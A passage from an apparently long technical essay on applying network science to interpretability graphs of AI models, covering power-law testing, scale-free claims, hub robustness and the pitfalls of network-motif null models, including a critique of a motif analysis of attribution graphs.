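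| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, this is strong evidence that the modules carry the information they are named after. Steering towards a particular wrong answer is a harder test than disrupting the right one, because almost any large disturbance can disrupt the right answer. For verbs, the method mostly failed. Changing the relation to "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" never worked, and the successes behind the 23% average came from capitalising words and giving their first letters.

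The researchers also found that readable labels were a poor guide to what a module does. None of the modules from prompts about Spain had a feature whose automatic description mentioned Spain, and some modules for the word "beautiful" included features supposedly about Scotland. A feature's description covers which texts activate the feature, not how the feature affects the output, so Deng and Jin's reading of their hubs and communities would need the same kind of check.

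## Is the network scale-free, and would it matter if it were?

In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with degree k is

p(k) = C k^−α

Here α is the exponent, and C makes the shares add up to 1. With an exponent of 2.5, doubling the degree divides the share of nodes by 2^2.5, or about 5.7, whether the degree goes from 10 edges to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Such a network is called scale-free because it has no typical degree.

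Saying that a network is scale-free is a much more specific claim than saying that it has hubs. People who make the claim usually want to conclude something about how the network grew or what would break it. Neither conclusion follows from the degrees alone, even if their distribution really is a power law.

### What the claim promised

In *Rare and everywhere*, Holme (2019) traces the claim to a 1999 paper by the physicists Barabási and Albert, who found power laws in three unrelated networks. They explained the power laws with a growth rule called preferential attachment. Each node that joins the network links to an existing node with a probability proportional to the existing node's degree, so a node with 30 edges is ten times as likely to gain the next link as a node with three. Early differences in degree therefore tend to grow, and the result is a power law with an exponent of 3. Barabási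 and Albert thought this pattern was universal, and within a few years other researchers had reported it in many more networks.

Soon afterwards, Physics World's *Strength is weakness on the Internet* reported an argument by Barabási and colleagues that the internet survives random faults for the same reason that it is vulnerable to attack. If degrees follow a power law with an exponent of 2.5, starting at one edge, about 3% of nodes have ten or more edges, but at least 32% of all edges touch these nodes. A random fault will nearly always hit a node with few edges, while an attacker who knows which nodes have the most can destroy about a third of the edges by removing 3% of the nodes.

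Other theoretical results require an exponent between 2 and 3. In that range, the average degree approaches a fixed value as the network grows, but the variance increases without limit. For example, in an infinite network with such an exponent, even a barely infectious disease can reach a large share of the population.

Studies of AI models now refer to the same ideas, including Kendiukhov's study of Geneformer and Deng and Jin's study of Gemma 3. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) links the tokens in a model's vocabulary according to their embeddings, the vectors the model learned for them, and reports a heavy-tailed degree distribution in every model studied. The work was partly motivated by a graph of which words occur together in text. That graph's exponent is close to the one expected from preferential attachment.

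### Why a straight line proves little

Taking logarithms of the power law gives log p(k) = log C − α log k, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For years, researchers who saw a roughly straight line on such a plot declared a power law.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential and a log-normal distribution, all starting at 15. A log-normal distribution describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. The plots of all three samples looked roughly straight.

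The log-normal looked straight because it bends slowly. On a log-log plot its slope is

−1 − (ln x − μ)/σ²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. Clauset and colleagues used σ = 2, so the slope steepens by only 0.58 for every tenfold increase in x, and with 100 values the noise easily hides that. The exponential bends faster, but 100 values from it typically span less than a factor of four, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over so short a range.

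Fitting a line to the plot also gives poor estimates of the exponent. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, but a line fitted to the histogram gave 1.5, with a stated error of only 0.1. This is probably because most values far out in the tail occur once or not at all. A logarithmic plot can't show the zeros, so the values that occur once form a flat row that makes the fitted line too shallow.

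Fitting the cumulative distribution, the share of nodes with at least k edges, worked better and gave 2.37 or 2.57 depending on the method. But these estimates also had error bars too small to include the true value. Data that don't follow a power law can still produce a high r² (the share of variance the line explains), so a high r² doesn't confirm the fit. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* warned in 2004 that such fits "can be grossly erroneous", and Li, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, advise against using the non-cumulative plots at all.

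### Testing a power law

Clauset and colleagues proposed a procedure that has since become standard in network science.

1. Choose the lower cut-off k_min, since real data rarely follow a power law down to the smallest values. For each candidate, fit a power law to the nodes at or above it and find the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fit. Keep the candidate with the smallest gap.
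2. Estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the data most probable. For whole-number degrees, a good approximation is α = 1 + n / Σ ln(k_i / (k_min − ½)), where the sum runs over the n nodes in the tail. The standard error is about (α − 1)/√n.
3. Test the fit by simulation. Generate artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the cut-off and resemble the real data below it, and repeat the first two steps on each. The p-value is the share of artificial sets that have a larger gap than the real data. Reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less.
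4. Fit other distributions, such as the log-normal and the exponential, to the same tail. The log of the likelihood ratio is positive if the power law makes the data more probable and negative if the alternative does. A separate p-value shows whether the sign could be due to chance.

Suppose the cut-off is 10 and five nodes have 10, 12, 15, 22 and 60 edges. The logarithms add up to 3.42, so the estimated exponent is α = 1 + 5/3.42 ≈ 2.46, with a standard error of 0.65. Five nodes are therefore too few to establish whether the exponent is between 2 and 3, the range that much of the theory requires.

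The p-value in step 3 works the opposite way from most p-values. A high one means that the test did not reject the power law, which happens easily with small data sets. With 100 values or fewer, the test typically failed to reject a power law even for the exponential and log-normal samples, so step 4 is necessary.

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets for which people had claimed or conjectured power laws. The power law passed in 17 cases. The seven failures included links to websites and the metabolic network of the bacterium *E. coli*, both from fields that had supplied the early examples. A network of yeast proteins passed, but with an exponent of 3.1 instead of the published 2.44, and a log-normal fitted it about equally well. Clauset and colleagues rated the support for a pure power law as "good" only for the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*, which aren't network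 data. They could rule out the log-normal only for the sizes of web downloads, where the power law failed too.

### Nearly 1,000 networks

Few of those 24 data sets were networks. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) applied the same procedure to 928 biological, technological, transport, social and information network data sets.

Many of these networks are directed, weighted or multilayered, so they have more than one degree distribution. A directed network, for example, has separate distributions for in-degree, out-degree and total degree. Broido and Clauset therefore converted each data set into one or more simple graphs. They discarded graphs with an average degree below 2 as too sparse to be scale-free, and those with an average degree above the square root of the number of nodes as too dense. They tested the remaining 3,662.

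Broido and Clauset then graded the evidence for scale-free structure in each data set. The share of data sets in each grade changed somewhat between their 2018 preprint, which covered 927 data sets, and the published version.

| Category | Requirement | Preprint | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Strong requirements hold for at least 90% of the graphs, and no alternative beats the power law in at least 95% | 4% | 4% |
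| Strong | Weak, and for at least half of the graphs the exponent is between 2 and 3 and no alternative beats the power law | 11% | 10% |
| Weak | Weakest, with at least 50 nodes in the tail | 24% | 19% |
| Weakest | the test can't reject a power law for at least half of the graphs | 33% | 29% |
| Super-Weak | no alternative beats the power law for at least half of the graphs, even if the power law itself fits badly | 52% | 46% |
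| Not Scale Free | neither Weakest nor Super-Weak | 43% | 49% |

The categories overlap, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The preprint's often-quoted abstract reports "strongest-possible" evidence for 4% of networks and "weakest-possible" evidence for 52%. The 52% refers to the Super-Weak category, not the one named Weakest, and a network can be Super-Weak even if the test firmly rejects a power law.

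The log-normal fitted better than the power law in 48% of data sets and worse in 12%, with the other 40% inconclusive. Even the exponential, which has a thin tail, fitted better than the power law more often than it fitted worse (41% against 33%). These comparisons slightly favour the power law because they use only the part of the data that the power law fits best.

The evidence varied by field. No social network reached the Strong category, whereas 28% of technological networks did. Most biological networks (63%) were Not Scale Free, but 6%, mainly metabolic networks, reached the top category. That is surprising because the *E. coli* network failed in the earlier study. Metabolic networks may differ between organisms, or the result may depend on how one draws the graph.

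The exact percentages don't mean much, because they depend on which networks people put in the database. Fungal growth networks made up 28% of the collection, and all of them were Not Scale Free, as we'd expect of something that grows across a surface. Without them, the Super-Weak share rises from 46% to 65%, but the Strongest share rises only from 4% to 5%. If a data set needs only one suitable graph to qualify, the Strongest share grows to 18%. Strong evidence is therefore still uncommon after either change, but the share of networks with some weak evidence could be anywhere from a quarter to two thirds.

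### Are they really rare?

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, object that Broido and Clauset were looking for too pure a power law. Real networks are noisy, and many processes shape them at once, so an exact power law is as unlikely as an object on Earth that moves without friction. Even preferential attachment doesn't produce an exact power law. Its degree distribution is proportional to 1/[k(k + 1)(k + 2)], so doubling the degree k from 1 to 2 divides the share of nodes by 4, while doubling it from 100 to 200 divides the share by 7.9. A pure power law with an exponent of 3 would divide it by 8 both times.

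Voitalov and colleagues therefore allow impure power laws of the form

P(k) = ℓ(k) k^−γ

where γ is the exponent and ℓ(k) is any function that changes slowly enough at very large k, such as a logarithm. (Their full definition is slightly wider and uses the cumulative distribution.) Below any fixed degree, the distribution can have any shape at all. They estimate the exponent with three methods that provably converge on the right value as the data grow, and count a network as power-law if all three put the exponent below 5. By this standard, 49% of the undirected networks in their collection of 115 had power-law degrees. In 24% of the directed networks both the in-degrees and the out-degrees qualified, and in 82% at least one of them did. They conclude that scale-free networks are "definitely not" rare.

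The objection to pure power laws is reasonable, although the cut-off in step 1 already removes much of the impurity at low degrees. But Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that no test on a finite network can show whether its degrees come from an impure power law, because at any given sample size some distributions outside the wider definition look as if they belong to it, and vice versa. They also call the limit of 5 arbitrary. The limit is generous, since for any exponent above 3 the variance is finite and the most dramatic theoretical results no longer apply.

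In *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019) test whether finite size alone can explain why a network's degree distribution departs from a power law. No node can have more edges than there are other nodes, so the tail of the distribution must fall below a power law in any real network. If this is the only departure, the point where the tail bends should shift predictably with network size. There is usually only one network to study, so they make smaller ones by picking a quarter, half or three quarters of its nodes at random, 100 times for each fraction. They then rescale the degree distributions and check whether they fall on the same curve. A further test compares how averages of powers of the degree grow with the numbers of nodes and edges.

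Serafino and colleagues first removed near-duplicates, including almost 100 of the fungal networks and more than 100 networks of Norwegian company boards. Of the 185 networks left, 27% passed strongly, 23% passed weakly and 50% failed. Among biological networks, 70% passed at least weakly, while 83% of infrastructure networks failed. The method can correctly reject a moderately wide log-normal distribution, but a very wide one passes. The smallest sample is a quarter of the size of the original network, so the method uses a narrow range of sizes to infer what an infinite network would look like.

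Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "scale-free" means. The three studies' most lenient categories contain 46%, 49% and 50% of their networks, though the close match is partly luck, because the collections and criteria differ. The percentages for the stricter categories are further apart because those categories have different requirements.

Holme describes two camps: one thinks of scale-free networks as ideal objects of infinite size, and the other as real, finite ones. For the first camp, a network that fails a test today might pass if it kept growing by the same rules. Holme suggests keeping both concepts under different names, and says that most network scientists had already come to care more about whether a tail is heavy than whether it follows a power law.

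Neural networks would be unusually good material for settling whether a network is scale-free, because researchers can train a larger model or a larger dictionary of features and see whether the tail of the degree distribution extends. They can't build a larger internet to run the same test. The comparison would have to allow for feature splitting, which changes the degrees by itself.

### A graph of 16,384 features

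Deng and Jin's transcoders have 16,384 features per layer, as do those in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026). Even a graph of that size is usually too small to determine the shape of the degree distribution's tail.

Suppose the degrees follow a power law with an exponent of 2.5 that starts at one edge. If we treat degree as continuous, the share of features with at least k edges is k^−1.5. The largest degree should be roughly where we expect only one feature to remain:

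16,384 × k^−1.5 = 1, so k = 16,384^(2/3) ≈ 645

(Allowing only whole-number degrees halves the expected counts in the tail and lowers this to about 405.) The largest degree also varies a lot by chance. It would be between 370 and 2,900 in 80% of such graphs, so the size of the top hub is very weak evidence about the exponent.

A power law that holds only from ten edges up is more realistic, and it leaves 518 features in the tail. The table compares their expected degrees with those of 518 features from a log-normal with μ = −2.5 and σ = 2, also starting at ten.

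| Edges | Features expected, power law | Features expected, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 518 | 518 |
| 20 or more | 183 | 190 |
| 50 or more | 46 | 43 |
| 100 or more | 16 | 12 |
| 200 or more | 6 | 3 |
| 500 or more | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The two distributions differ noticeably only above 100 edges, where there are at most about 16 features. The likelihood-ratio test gives a score in standard deviations, and a score of about 1.64 favours one distribution over the other at p < 0.1. If the degrees came from this power law, the average score against this log-normal would be 0.95, so the test would favour the power law about a quarter of the time and would nearly always be inconclusive otherwise. A log-normal fitted to the data, instead of fixed in advance, would be even harder to rule out.

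The internet data that Clauset and colleagues tested are similar in size. They cover 22,688 groups of computers, but the power law describes only the roughly 770 with at least 21 edges. The power law passed the test (p = 0.29), and the comparison with the log-normal was inconclusive (p = 0.42). A power law that turns into an exponential at high degrees fitted better than the pure one.

Denser graphs have the opposite problem, because the power law calls for a larger maximum degree than the graph allows. If the power law starts at k_min edges instead of one, the expected largest degree is 645 times k_min. Once k_min reaches 26, that is more than the number of other features in the graph, so the degrees cannot follow the power law through the end of its tail. A power law starting at 26 edges has an average degree of only about 78, and co-activation graphs can easily be denser than that.

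The formula also assumes that each node's degree is independent of the others. Serafino and colleagues found that the largest degree in real networks grew more slowly, roughly as N^(1/α) instead of N^(1/(α−1)). With α = 2.5, quadrupling the dictionary's size would then multiply the largest degree by 1.7 instead of 2.5.

The tail of Kendiukhov's edge counts is thinner than an exponential's at 500 and 1,000 edges, and the highest count is also lower than we would expect from an exponential with the same mean, at 2,138 edges instead of about 3,050. The automatic labels connect the feature with that count to switching genes off.

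### The same degrees, wired differently

Even if the power law is real, the argument that attacks on hubs would break the network still depends on the hubs being in the middle of the network.

Nine nodes, one with four edges, four with two and four with one, can be connected in different ways. In one arrangement, the hub is in the centre with four arms of two nodes each, and removing it breaks the network into four pairs. In another, the hub connects to three single nodes and to one end of a chain of five. Removing the hub then cuts off the three single nodes but leaves the chain intact. Removing the chain node next to the hub, which has only two edges, does more damage by one common measure, because the largest remaining piece has four nodes instead of five.

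Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, made the same point with larger networks whose degrees follow a power law. They drew four graphs with identical degrees, and measured how strongly high-degree nodes link to one another:

s = Σ d_i d_j

The sum runs over all edges, and d_i and d_j are the degrees of the two nodes that an edge joins. Dividing s by its largest possible value for the same set of node degrees gives a score S of at most 1. In the nine-node example, s is 40 with the hub in the centre, so S is 1, and s is 34 with the hub at the edge, so S is 0.85.

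One of the four graphs had the highest possible score, with its hubs in the core. Another, which scored 0.34, imitated Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network. Abilene's core was a sparse mesh of fast routers in 11 cities, each with few connections. Routers with many connections were only at the edge, where they gathered traffic from users. The core was sparse because long-distance links are too expensive to build many, and because a router can handle only so much total traffic, so it can have many slow connections or a few fast ones.

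With realistic limits on the routers, the Abilene-like graph could carry about 576 gigabits per second, while the graph with hubs in the core could carry only 4.9 because its hubs became bottlenecks. The second graph was indeed fragile when Doyle and colleagues removed its hubs. The Abilene-like graph tolerated the removal of even the nodes whose loss did the most damage, which were core routers with few connections. Losing one of its high-degree routers only disconnected local users. After substantial damage, the Abilene-like graph still carried more traffic than the other graph did intact.

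A low S doesn't guarantee a good design, since a third graph, built around a chain, scored 0.33 and performed badly. But the comparison shows that a power law alone can't establish fragility. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* reached a similar conclusion about a different kind of internet map. It describes experiments that rewired three networks in controlled ways and found that robustness also depended on triangles, communities and whether hubs link to other hubs.

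Doyle and colleagues argue that so many people expected hubs to be in the core because random construction almost always puts them there. A graph grown by preferential attachment scored 0.61, and shuffling the edges of the Abilene-like graph while keeping its degrees quickly ruined its performance. A random process is extremely unlikely to produce a graph like Abilene, but engineers choose how to connect routers.

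Training connects features by adjusting weights to reduce a loss, not by chance, so in this respect a trained model is more like a designed network than a randomly grown one. We therefore can't assume that its hubs are where they would be in a random graph. The similarity to a designed network doesn't tell us where they are, though, because training has no cable costs or limits on router traffic.

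### What a power law would tell us about a trained model

A heavy-tailed degree distribution, whether a power law or a wide log-normal, makes the average degree a poor description of the graph, and small samples will usually miss the most connected nodes. In the example with 16,384 features, one in 1,000 has at least 100 edges, so a random sample of 100 features would have only about a 10% chance of including one of them. Li and colleagues similarly argue that central hubs require degrees to vary a great deal but not to follow a power law.

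The exact form of the degree distribution would matter more for extrapolation, such as predicting how large the top hub would be in a dictionary of a million features. A power law and a log-normal that are similar at 16,384 features can give very different predictions at a million. Training the larger dictionary would still be a safer way to find out.

A power law would not establish how the structure formed. Broido and Clauset note that several mechanisms can produce the same degree distribution, and the firing rates of independent features are another possible source. Preferential attachment in its original form can't apply to a model or dictionary whose size is fixed before training, because no new nodes arrive, but existing nodes could still gain edges in a similar way. One could test this by saving copies of a model during training and checking whether nodes that already have more edges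 gain new ones faster. That would be better evidence than the shape of the final distribution.

Even if the network were scale-free, we also could not infer from that what breaks the model. The original argument measures damage by whether the network falls into disconnected pieces. The token graphs in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* are already split into many small clusters, so removing a hub can at most break up its own cluster. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past any single head or feature, and a model can fail badly while all its parts remain connected.

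Kendiukhov suggests that the hubs in Geneformer are bottlenecks through which information must flow. But a feature can influence 2,000 others without being the only route to any of them. Node A in the six-node example is likewise not the only route to the nodes it influences. To call a hub a bottleneck, one would have to show that information can't take another route.

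## Do recurring wiring patterns show how a network computes?

A recurring wiring pattern can suggest how a network computes, but counting such patterns can't confirm it. Researchers started counting them because nodes with the same degrees can be connected in very different ways, as the internet graphs showed. Motifs are patterns that are more common in a network than in comparable random graphs. In a network whose signals run only one way, such as a transformer, a pattern can easily pass the usual test for motifs just because of that one-way flow.

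### Counting patterns of three and four nodes

The standard method comes from Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*.

1. Count every connected pattern of three or four nodes. With directed edges, there are 13 possible patterns of three nodes and 199 of four.
2. Rewire the network at random, keeping the number of incoming and outgoing edges of every node. Repeat this 1,000 times and count the patterns in each version.
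3. Compute each pattern's z-score from these counts.
4. Call the pattern a motif if fewer than 1% of the random networks contain it as often as the real one does. It must also occur at least four times with completely separate nodes.

For four-node patterns, the random networks also contain each three-node pattern as often as the real network does, so a larger pattern can't score highly just because it contains a smaller motif.

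The best-known motif is the feedforward loop, in which X sends an edge to Y, and both X and Y send edges to Z. X influences Z both directly and through Y. Milo and colleagues found this loop in several unrelated networks.

| Network | Nodes | Edges | Feedforward loops | In random networks | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in *E. coli* | 424 | 519 | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Gene regulation in yeast | 685 | 1,052 | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
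| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 252 | 509 | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| An electronic logic chip | 10,383 | 14,240 | 424 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |

In food webs, by contrast, the loop was rarer than expected by chance. Milo and colleagues suggested that motifs could be the basic building blocks of most networks, and that networks which process information share some of them. They acknowledged that the method would miss important patterns that are not unusually common.

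The z-score depends heavily on the null model. Itzkovitz and Alon's *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks* gives the expected number of feedforward loops in a uniform random graph as the cube of the average out-degree, which is about 1.8 for 519 edges and 424 genes. *Book Review*, a summary of Alon's textbook on biological circuits, reports 42 loops in *E. coli* against 1.7 ± 1.3 in a random network, about what a uniform random graph would give. With that null model, the z-score is 31 instead of 10 for nearly the same number of loops.

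### What the loop does in bacteria

Alon's group also proposed a function for the loop. Suppose X and Y are proteins that switch genes on, and gene Z needs both. When a signal activates X, the cell starts to make Y, whose level rises as

Y(t) = Y_max (1 − e^(−αt))

where α is the rate at which Y disappears. Gene Z stays off until Y reaches a threshold K, which takes

T = (1/α) ln[1 / (1 − K/Y_max)]

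If K is half of Y_max, the delay is 0.69/α, the half-life of Y. A signal shorter than this never switches Z on. When a longer signal stops, X becomes inactive and Z switches off at once.

In 2003 Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon tested this in living *E. coli*. The genes for digesting the sugar arabinose are part of such a loop. They switched on about 20 minutes later than a comparable set of genes without one, but switched off without an extra delay. This is good evidence of function because the researchers derived a specific, unusual prediction from the wiring and then confirmed it by measurement.

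But the prediction also relied on facts that the wiring doesn't contain. If either X or Y is enough to switch Z on, the same loop responds at once when the signal starts and continues for a while after it stops. Each of the three edges can also either activate or repress, which gives eight versions of the loop. Some of these produce a short pulse instead of a delay. According to *Book Review*, two of the eight make up 80% of the loops in *E. coli*, so an account of those two covers most cases there, but we can't assume the same for another network.

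Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) made this point about another motif, the bi-fan, in which two nodes each send edges to the same two targets. They modelled it with differential equations, using a wide range of biologically plausible parameter values and several variants known from yeast, and found no characteristic behaviour. The same pattern could even respond in opposite ways, depending on the parameters and the internal details.

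### Motifs that nobody selected

Milo and colleagues had taken the high counts as a sign of design, by evolution or by engineers. In *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004) objected that other processes can produce them. Neurons in *C. elegans* connect mostly to nearby neurons, but the random networks used for comparison ignore position. To show the effect, they placed 900 nodes on a 30 by 30 grid and linked them at random, with a probability that fell with distance. This procedure doesn't favour any pattern, yet the feedforward loop, the bi-fan and a third motif found in the worm all had z-scores above 2.

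This happens because closeness creates triangles. If Y and Z are both near X, they are probably near each other.

Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied in the same issue of *Science* with *Response to comment on "network motifs"*. The next month, two of them, Itzkovitz and Alon, worked out mathematically which patterns such spatial wiring produces. They confirmed that in a large enough network, distance alone turns every pattern with at least as many edges as nodes into a motif. They then looked for quantities that could still distinguish a real network from a merely spatial one.

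The ratio of cyclic triangles (X→Y→Z→X) to feedforward loops is 1 to 3 in the simplest spatial model, whatever the number of dimensions and however the chance of a link falls with distance. In the worm it is 1 to 22, and 0 to 40 among strong connections only, so the simplest model does not fit the worm. However, the worm's signals mostly run from sensory neurons towards muscles, and a spatial model in which all edges point one way also has no cyclic triangles.

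A better argument for Alon's group comes from two four-node patterns whose nodes have the same degrees. The one-way spatial model predicts that one pattern will appear about 0.8 times as often as the other. In the worm, the ratio is close to that among all connections (0.84) but only 0.08 among strong ones. One-way spatial wiring therefore explains part of the worm's profile, but apparently not the structure of its strongest connections.

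Learning is another possible source of motifs. *STDP-driven networks and the C. elegans neuronal network* (2010) describes simulations of 100 or 200 neurons that all start connected to one another. A connection grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. After the weak connections were pruned, four versions of the simulation showed much the same over- and under-represented three-node patterns as the worm's network. The rule adjusts each connection separately, so these patterns can arise without evolution or the learning rule selecting them as wholes.

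Artzy-Randrup and colleagues accepted that experiments had shown some motifs to be useful, but objected to inferring this from the counts. They also grew networks by preferential attachment, and the result matters more for neural networks than the grid does. These networks always had significantly more feedforward loops than the random networks if all edges pointed from older to newer nodes, and significantly fewer if the edge directions were random.

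### Triangles in a graph without cycles

In a triangle of three nodes joined by single edges, each edge can point either way, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements. Two of them are cycles, one in each direction, and the other six are feedforward loops. If the directions are random, a quarter of triangles are therefore cycles on average, which is the 1 to 3 ratio of cycles to feedforward loops above.

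In a transformer, an edge can only run from an earlier part to a later one. If X comes before Y and Y before Z, the only possible triangle is X→Y, Y→Z and X→Z, so every triangle is a feedforward loop. In a null model that ignores this order, some triangles are cycles, so the real network seems to have more feedforward loops than expected, even if its edges are otherwise random.

The resulting z-score can be calculated for a simple case. Take a graph with T triangles and no cycles, and let the null model keep every link but choose its direction by tossing a coin. The expected number of feedforward loops is 3T/4. Two triangles share at most one edge, and the direction of that edge doesn't affect the chance that either is cyclic, so the variance is the same as for T independent tosses, 3T/16. The real graph has T loops, which gives

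z = (T − 3T/4) / √(3T/16) = √(T/3)

The z-score is 10 with 300 triangles and 26 with about 2,000, but in both cases the test has detected only that signals run forwards.

Keeping every node's degree reduces this effect, because a node with no incoming edges can't be part of a cycle in the random graphs either. Removing the effect entirely requires the ordered version of the configuration model described earlier, which keeps both the degrees and the order.

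Under such a null model, three-node patterns turn out to contain very little information. Consider all two-step paths X→Y→Z. Without cycles, either X and Z are not linked, which makes an open chain, or X also points to Z, which makes a feedforward loop. The number of two-step paths through a node is its in-degree times its out-degree, so

open chains + feedforward loops = Σ k_in(i) · k_out(i)

The right-hand side depends only on the degrees. If the null model preserves the degrees and forbids double edges, each additional loop means exactly one fewer open chain, so the two patterns have z-scores of equal size and opposite sign.

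The six-node example from the first section shows this. Its four two-step paths are all open chains. Replacing the edges A→F and B→E with A→E and B→F changes no degrees and keeps the order, but A, C and E now form a feedforward loop, and only three open chains remain.

The same argument applies to a node that sends edges to two unlinked nodes and to one that receives edges from two unlinked nodes. All the three-node z-scores therefore depend on a single number, the graph's triangle count compared with the count expected from its degrees and order.

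### The 99 attribution graphs

In April 2026 the website Neuronpedia publicised a tool that counts motifs in attribution graphs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) credits the tool to Michael J. Kenney. Kenney applied it to 99 graphs from the website, with 24 to 433 nodes each, and compared each graph with 1,000 rewired versions. An online forum automatically rejected Kenney's write-up under its rule against text that relies heavily on language models, but the rejection has no bearing on whether the numbers are right.

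Every graph had more feedforward loops than its random versions, with an average z-score of 25.7. Another pattern had an average z-score of 19.8 and was over-represented in 97% of the graphs. Five patterns with a mutual edge (two nodes that point to each other) had average z-scores between −15 and −17. The rewiring was supposed to keep edges pointing from earlier to later layers, so Kenney concluded that feedforward loops were far more common than the nodes' degrees could explain, "even accounting for acyclicity".

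The scores suggest that the null model did not preserve the order of the nodes. If edges can only point forwards, no random graph can contain a mutual edge. The real graphs have none either, so the z-score would be zero divided by zero. A score of −15 is possible only if the random graphs contained mutual edges. Kenney also reports that cyclic triangles were under-represented in 98% of the graphs, which is impossible with an order-preserving null model because its random graphs would contain no cyclic triangles.

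The positive scores also support this. Kenney describes the pattern that scored 19.8 partly as a chain and partly as one node sending to two others. If the null model kept degrees and order, either pattern would have a negative score whenever feedforward loops had a positive one. All of this is an inference from the published scores, and checking the random graphs in the tool's code for mutual edges would confirm or refute it.

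If the inference is right, the 25.7 isn't evidence of a special preference for feedforward loops. Kenney's graph for a prompt that asks how to make a bomb has 69 nodes and 876 edges. A random graph of that size would have about 2,700 triangles, and if all its edges pointed forwards, its z-score under the coin-toss null model would be about 30. Kenney's score for the bomb-prompt graph was 19.0. The null models differ, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but edge direction alone can produce scores of this size.

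It would also explain why the patterns' relative scores were similar across nine kinds of task, three language models and two kinds of transcoder. All of these graphs lack cycles, and comparing any such graph with random graphs that have them would give roughly this profile. Kenney did find that the scores of 11 of the 16 possible three-node patterns (a count that includes unconnected ones) differed significantly between tasks. But only six of the 16 can occur in a graph without cycles, so at least five of the 11 never appeared in the real graphs. Their scores can have differed between tasks only because the random graphs did.

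I expect attribution graphs still have more triangles than their degrees and order imply, but for an ordinary reason. Features with similar meanings are likely to read and write similar directions, so they will tend to be linked to one another. Several of the strongest loops in Kenney's graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" link features for the same concept in different layers, such as "capital" in layers 14, 15 and 16. This is the same effect as in the grid experiment, with closeness of meaning instead of distance. Itzkovitz and Alon note that their spatial model also covers networks in which "distance" means a difference in the nodes' properties.

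Dense groups of features inflate the counts further. If 20 features, each in a different layer, are all linked to one another, their 190 edges form 1,140 feedforward loops. Chen, Matejek and colleagues warn that motif counts can mislead in this way, because many of the copies share nodes and edges. One dense group explains all 1,140 loops, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

*Compression-based inference of network motif sets* (2023) offers an alternative that deals with overlapping patterns. It looks for the set of patterns that together give the shortest description of the network, so it keeps a pattern only if it shortens the description beyond what the others achieve. The method needs no null model chosen in advance and has been tried on maps of animal nervous systems. For a transformer, the description would still have to take the order of the layers as given. Otherwise, feedforward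 loops might shorten it just because they record the direction of the edges.

Counting patterns also ignores edge weights, so a strong edge and a barely surviving one count the same. *Weighted network motifs as random walk patterns* (Picciolo, Ruzzenenti and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work that scores a pattern by the geometric mean of its weights, called its intensity, and divides this by the ordinary mean to get its coherence. A loop with weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 has a coherence of 1. A loop with weights of 2.6, 0.05 and 0.05 has the same ordinary mean but a coherence of only about 0.2, because two of its edges are very weak. In the metabolic network of *E. coli*, including the weights reversed some of the results. Attribution graphs also have negative weights, so using a geometric mean on them requires some adjustment.

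### Motifs before and after training

Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for motifs in the trained weights themselves. They trained a small network with layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 neurons to sort artificial data into four classes, using two data sets with different structures and three ways of setting the initial weights. They counted motifs of four and six nodes before and after training. There could be no triangles because edges ran only between neighbouring layers.

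The same two four-node patterns stood out under all three ways of setting the weights. Both are also common in the networks of proteins that carry signals inside cells, and the researchers suggest that the two kinds of network may process information similarly. With two of the three methods, however, the patterns already stood out before training, and the network also learned faster with those two. Zambra and colleagues think the patterns may have helped, but these methods also change the sizes of the weights, which by itself affects how fast a network learns.

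The researchers warn that the motifs might simply come from the layered design. Comparing the network before and after training helps address this because the layers stay the same. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers had to choose cut-offs for which weights count as edges, and training can change how many weights pass them. As a better test, they suggest starting the network with the patterns that are normally rare and seeing whether training removes them.

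Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2025), in *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, used a much larger sample of 350 networks, each trained from different random weights to control the flight of a simulated hawkmoth. They then repeatedly deleted the smallest weights and retrained until 98% of the weights were gone. In the pruned networks, every pattern they examined was on average more than ten standard deviations above or below its count in random networks. Chains were rare, while neurons with several inputs or several outputs were common. The pattern profiles were similar across the 350 networks.

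The random networks kept the number of neurons and connections in each layer, but not the degrees of individual neurons, so some of the scores are much less informative than they look. A neuron with k inputs contributes k(k − 1)/2 converging pairs. If ten edges lead to five neurons and each receives two, there are five such pairs, but if one neuron receives six and the others one each, there are 15. The count depends only on the in-degrees, so a high score means that inputs are unevenly distributed, and the high score would disappear under a null model that keeps each neuron's degree.

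The number of chains also depends only on degrees, through the sum over all neurons of in-degree times out-degree. Few chains means that neurons with many inputs tended to have few outputs. That may be a useful finding about pruned networks, but one can state it without mentioning motifs. Only the four-node patterns in the study could contain more information than the degrees, but uneven degrees raise their counts too.

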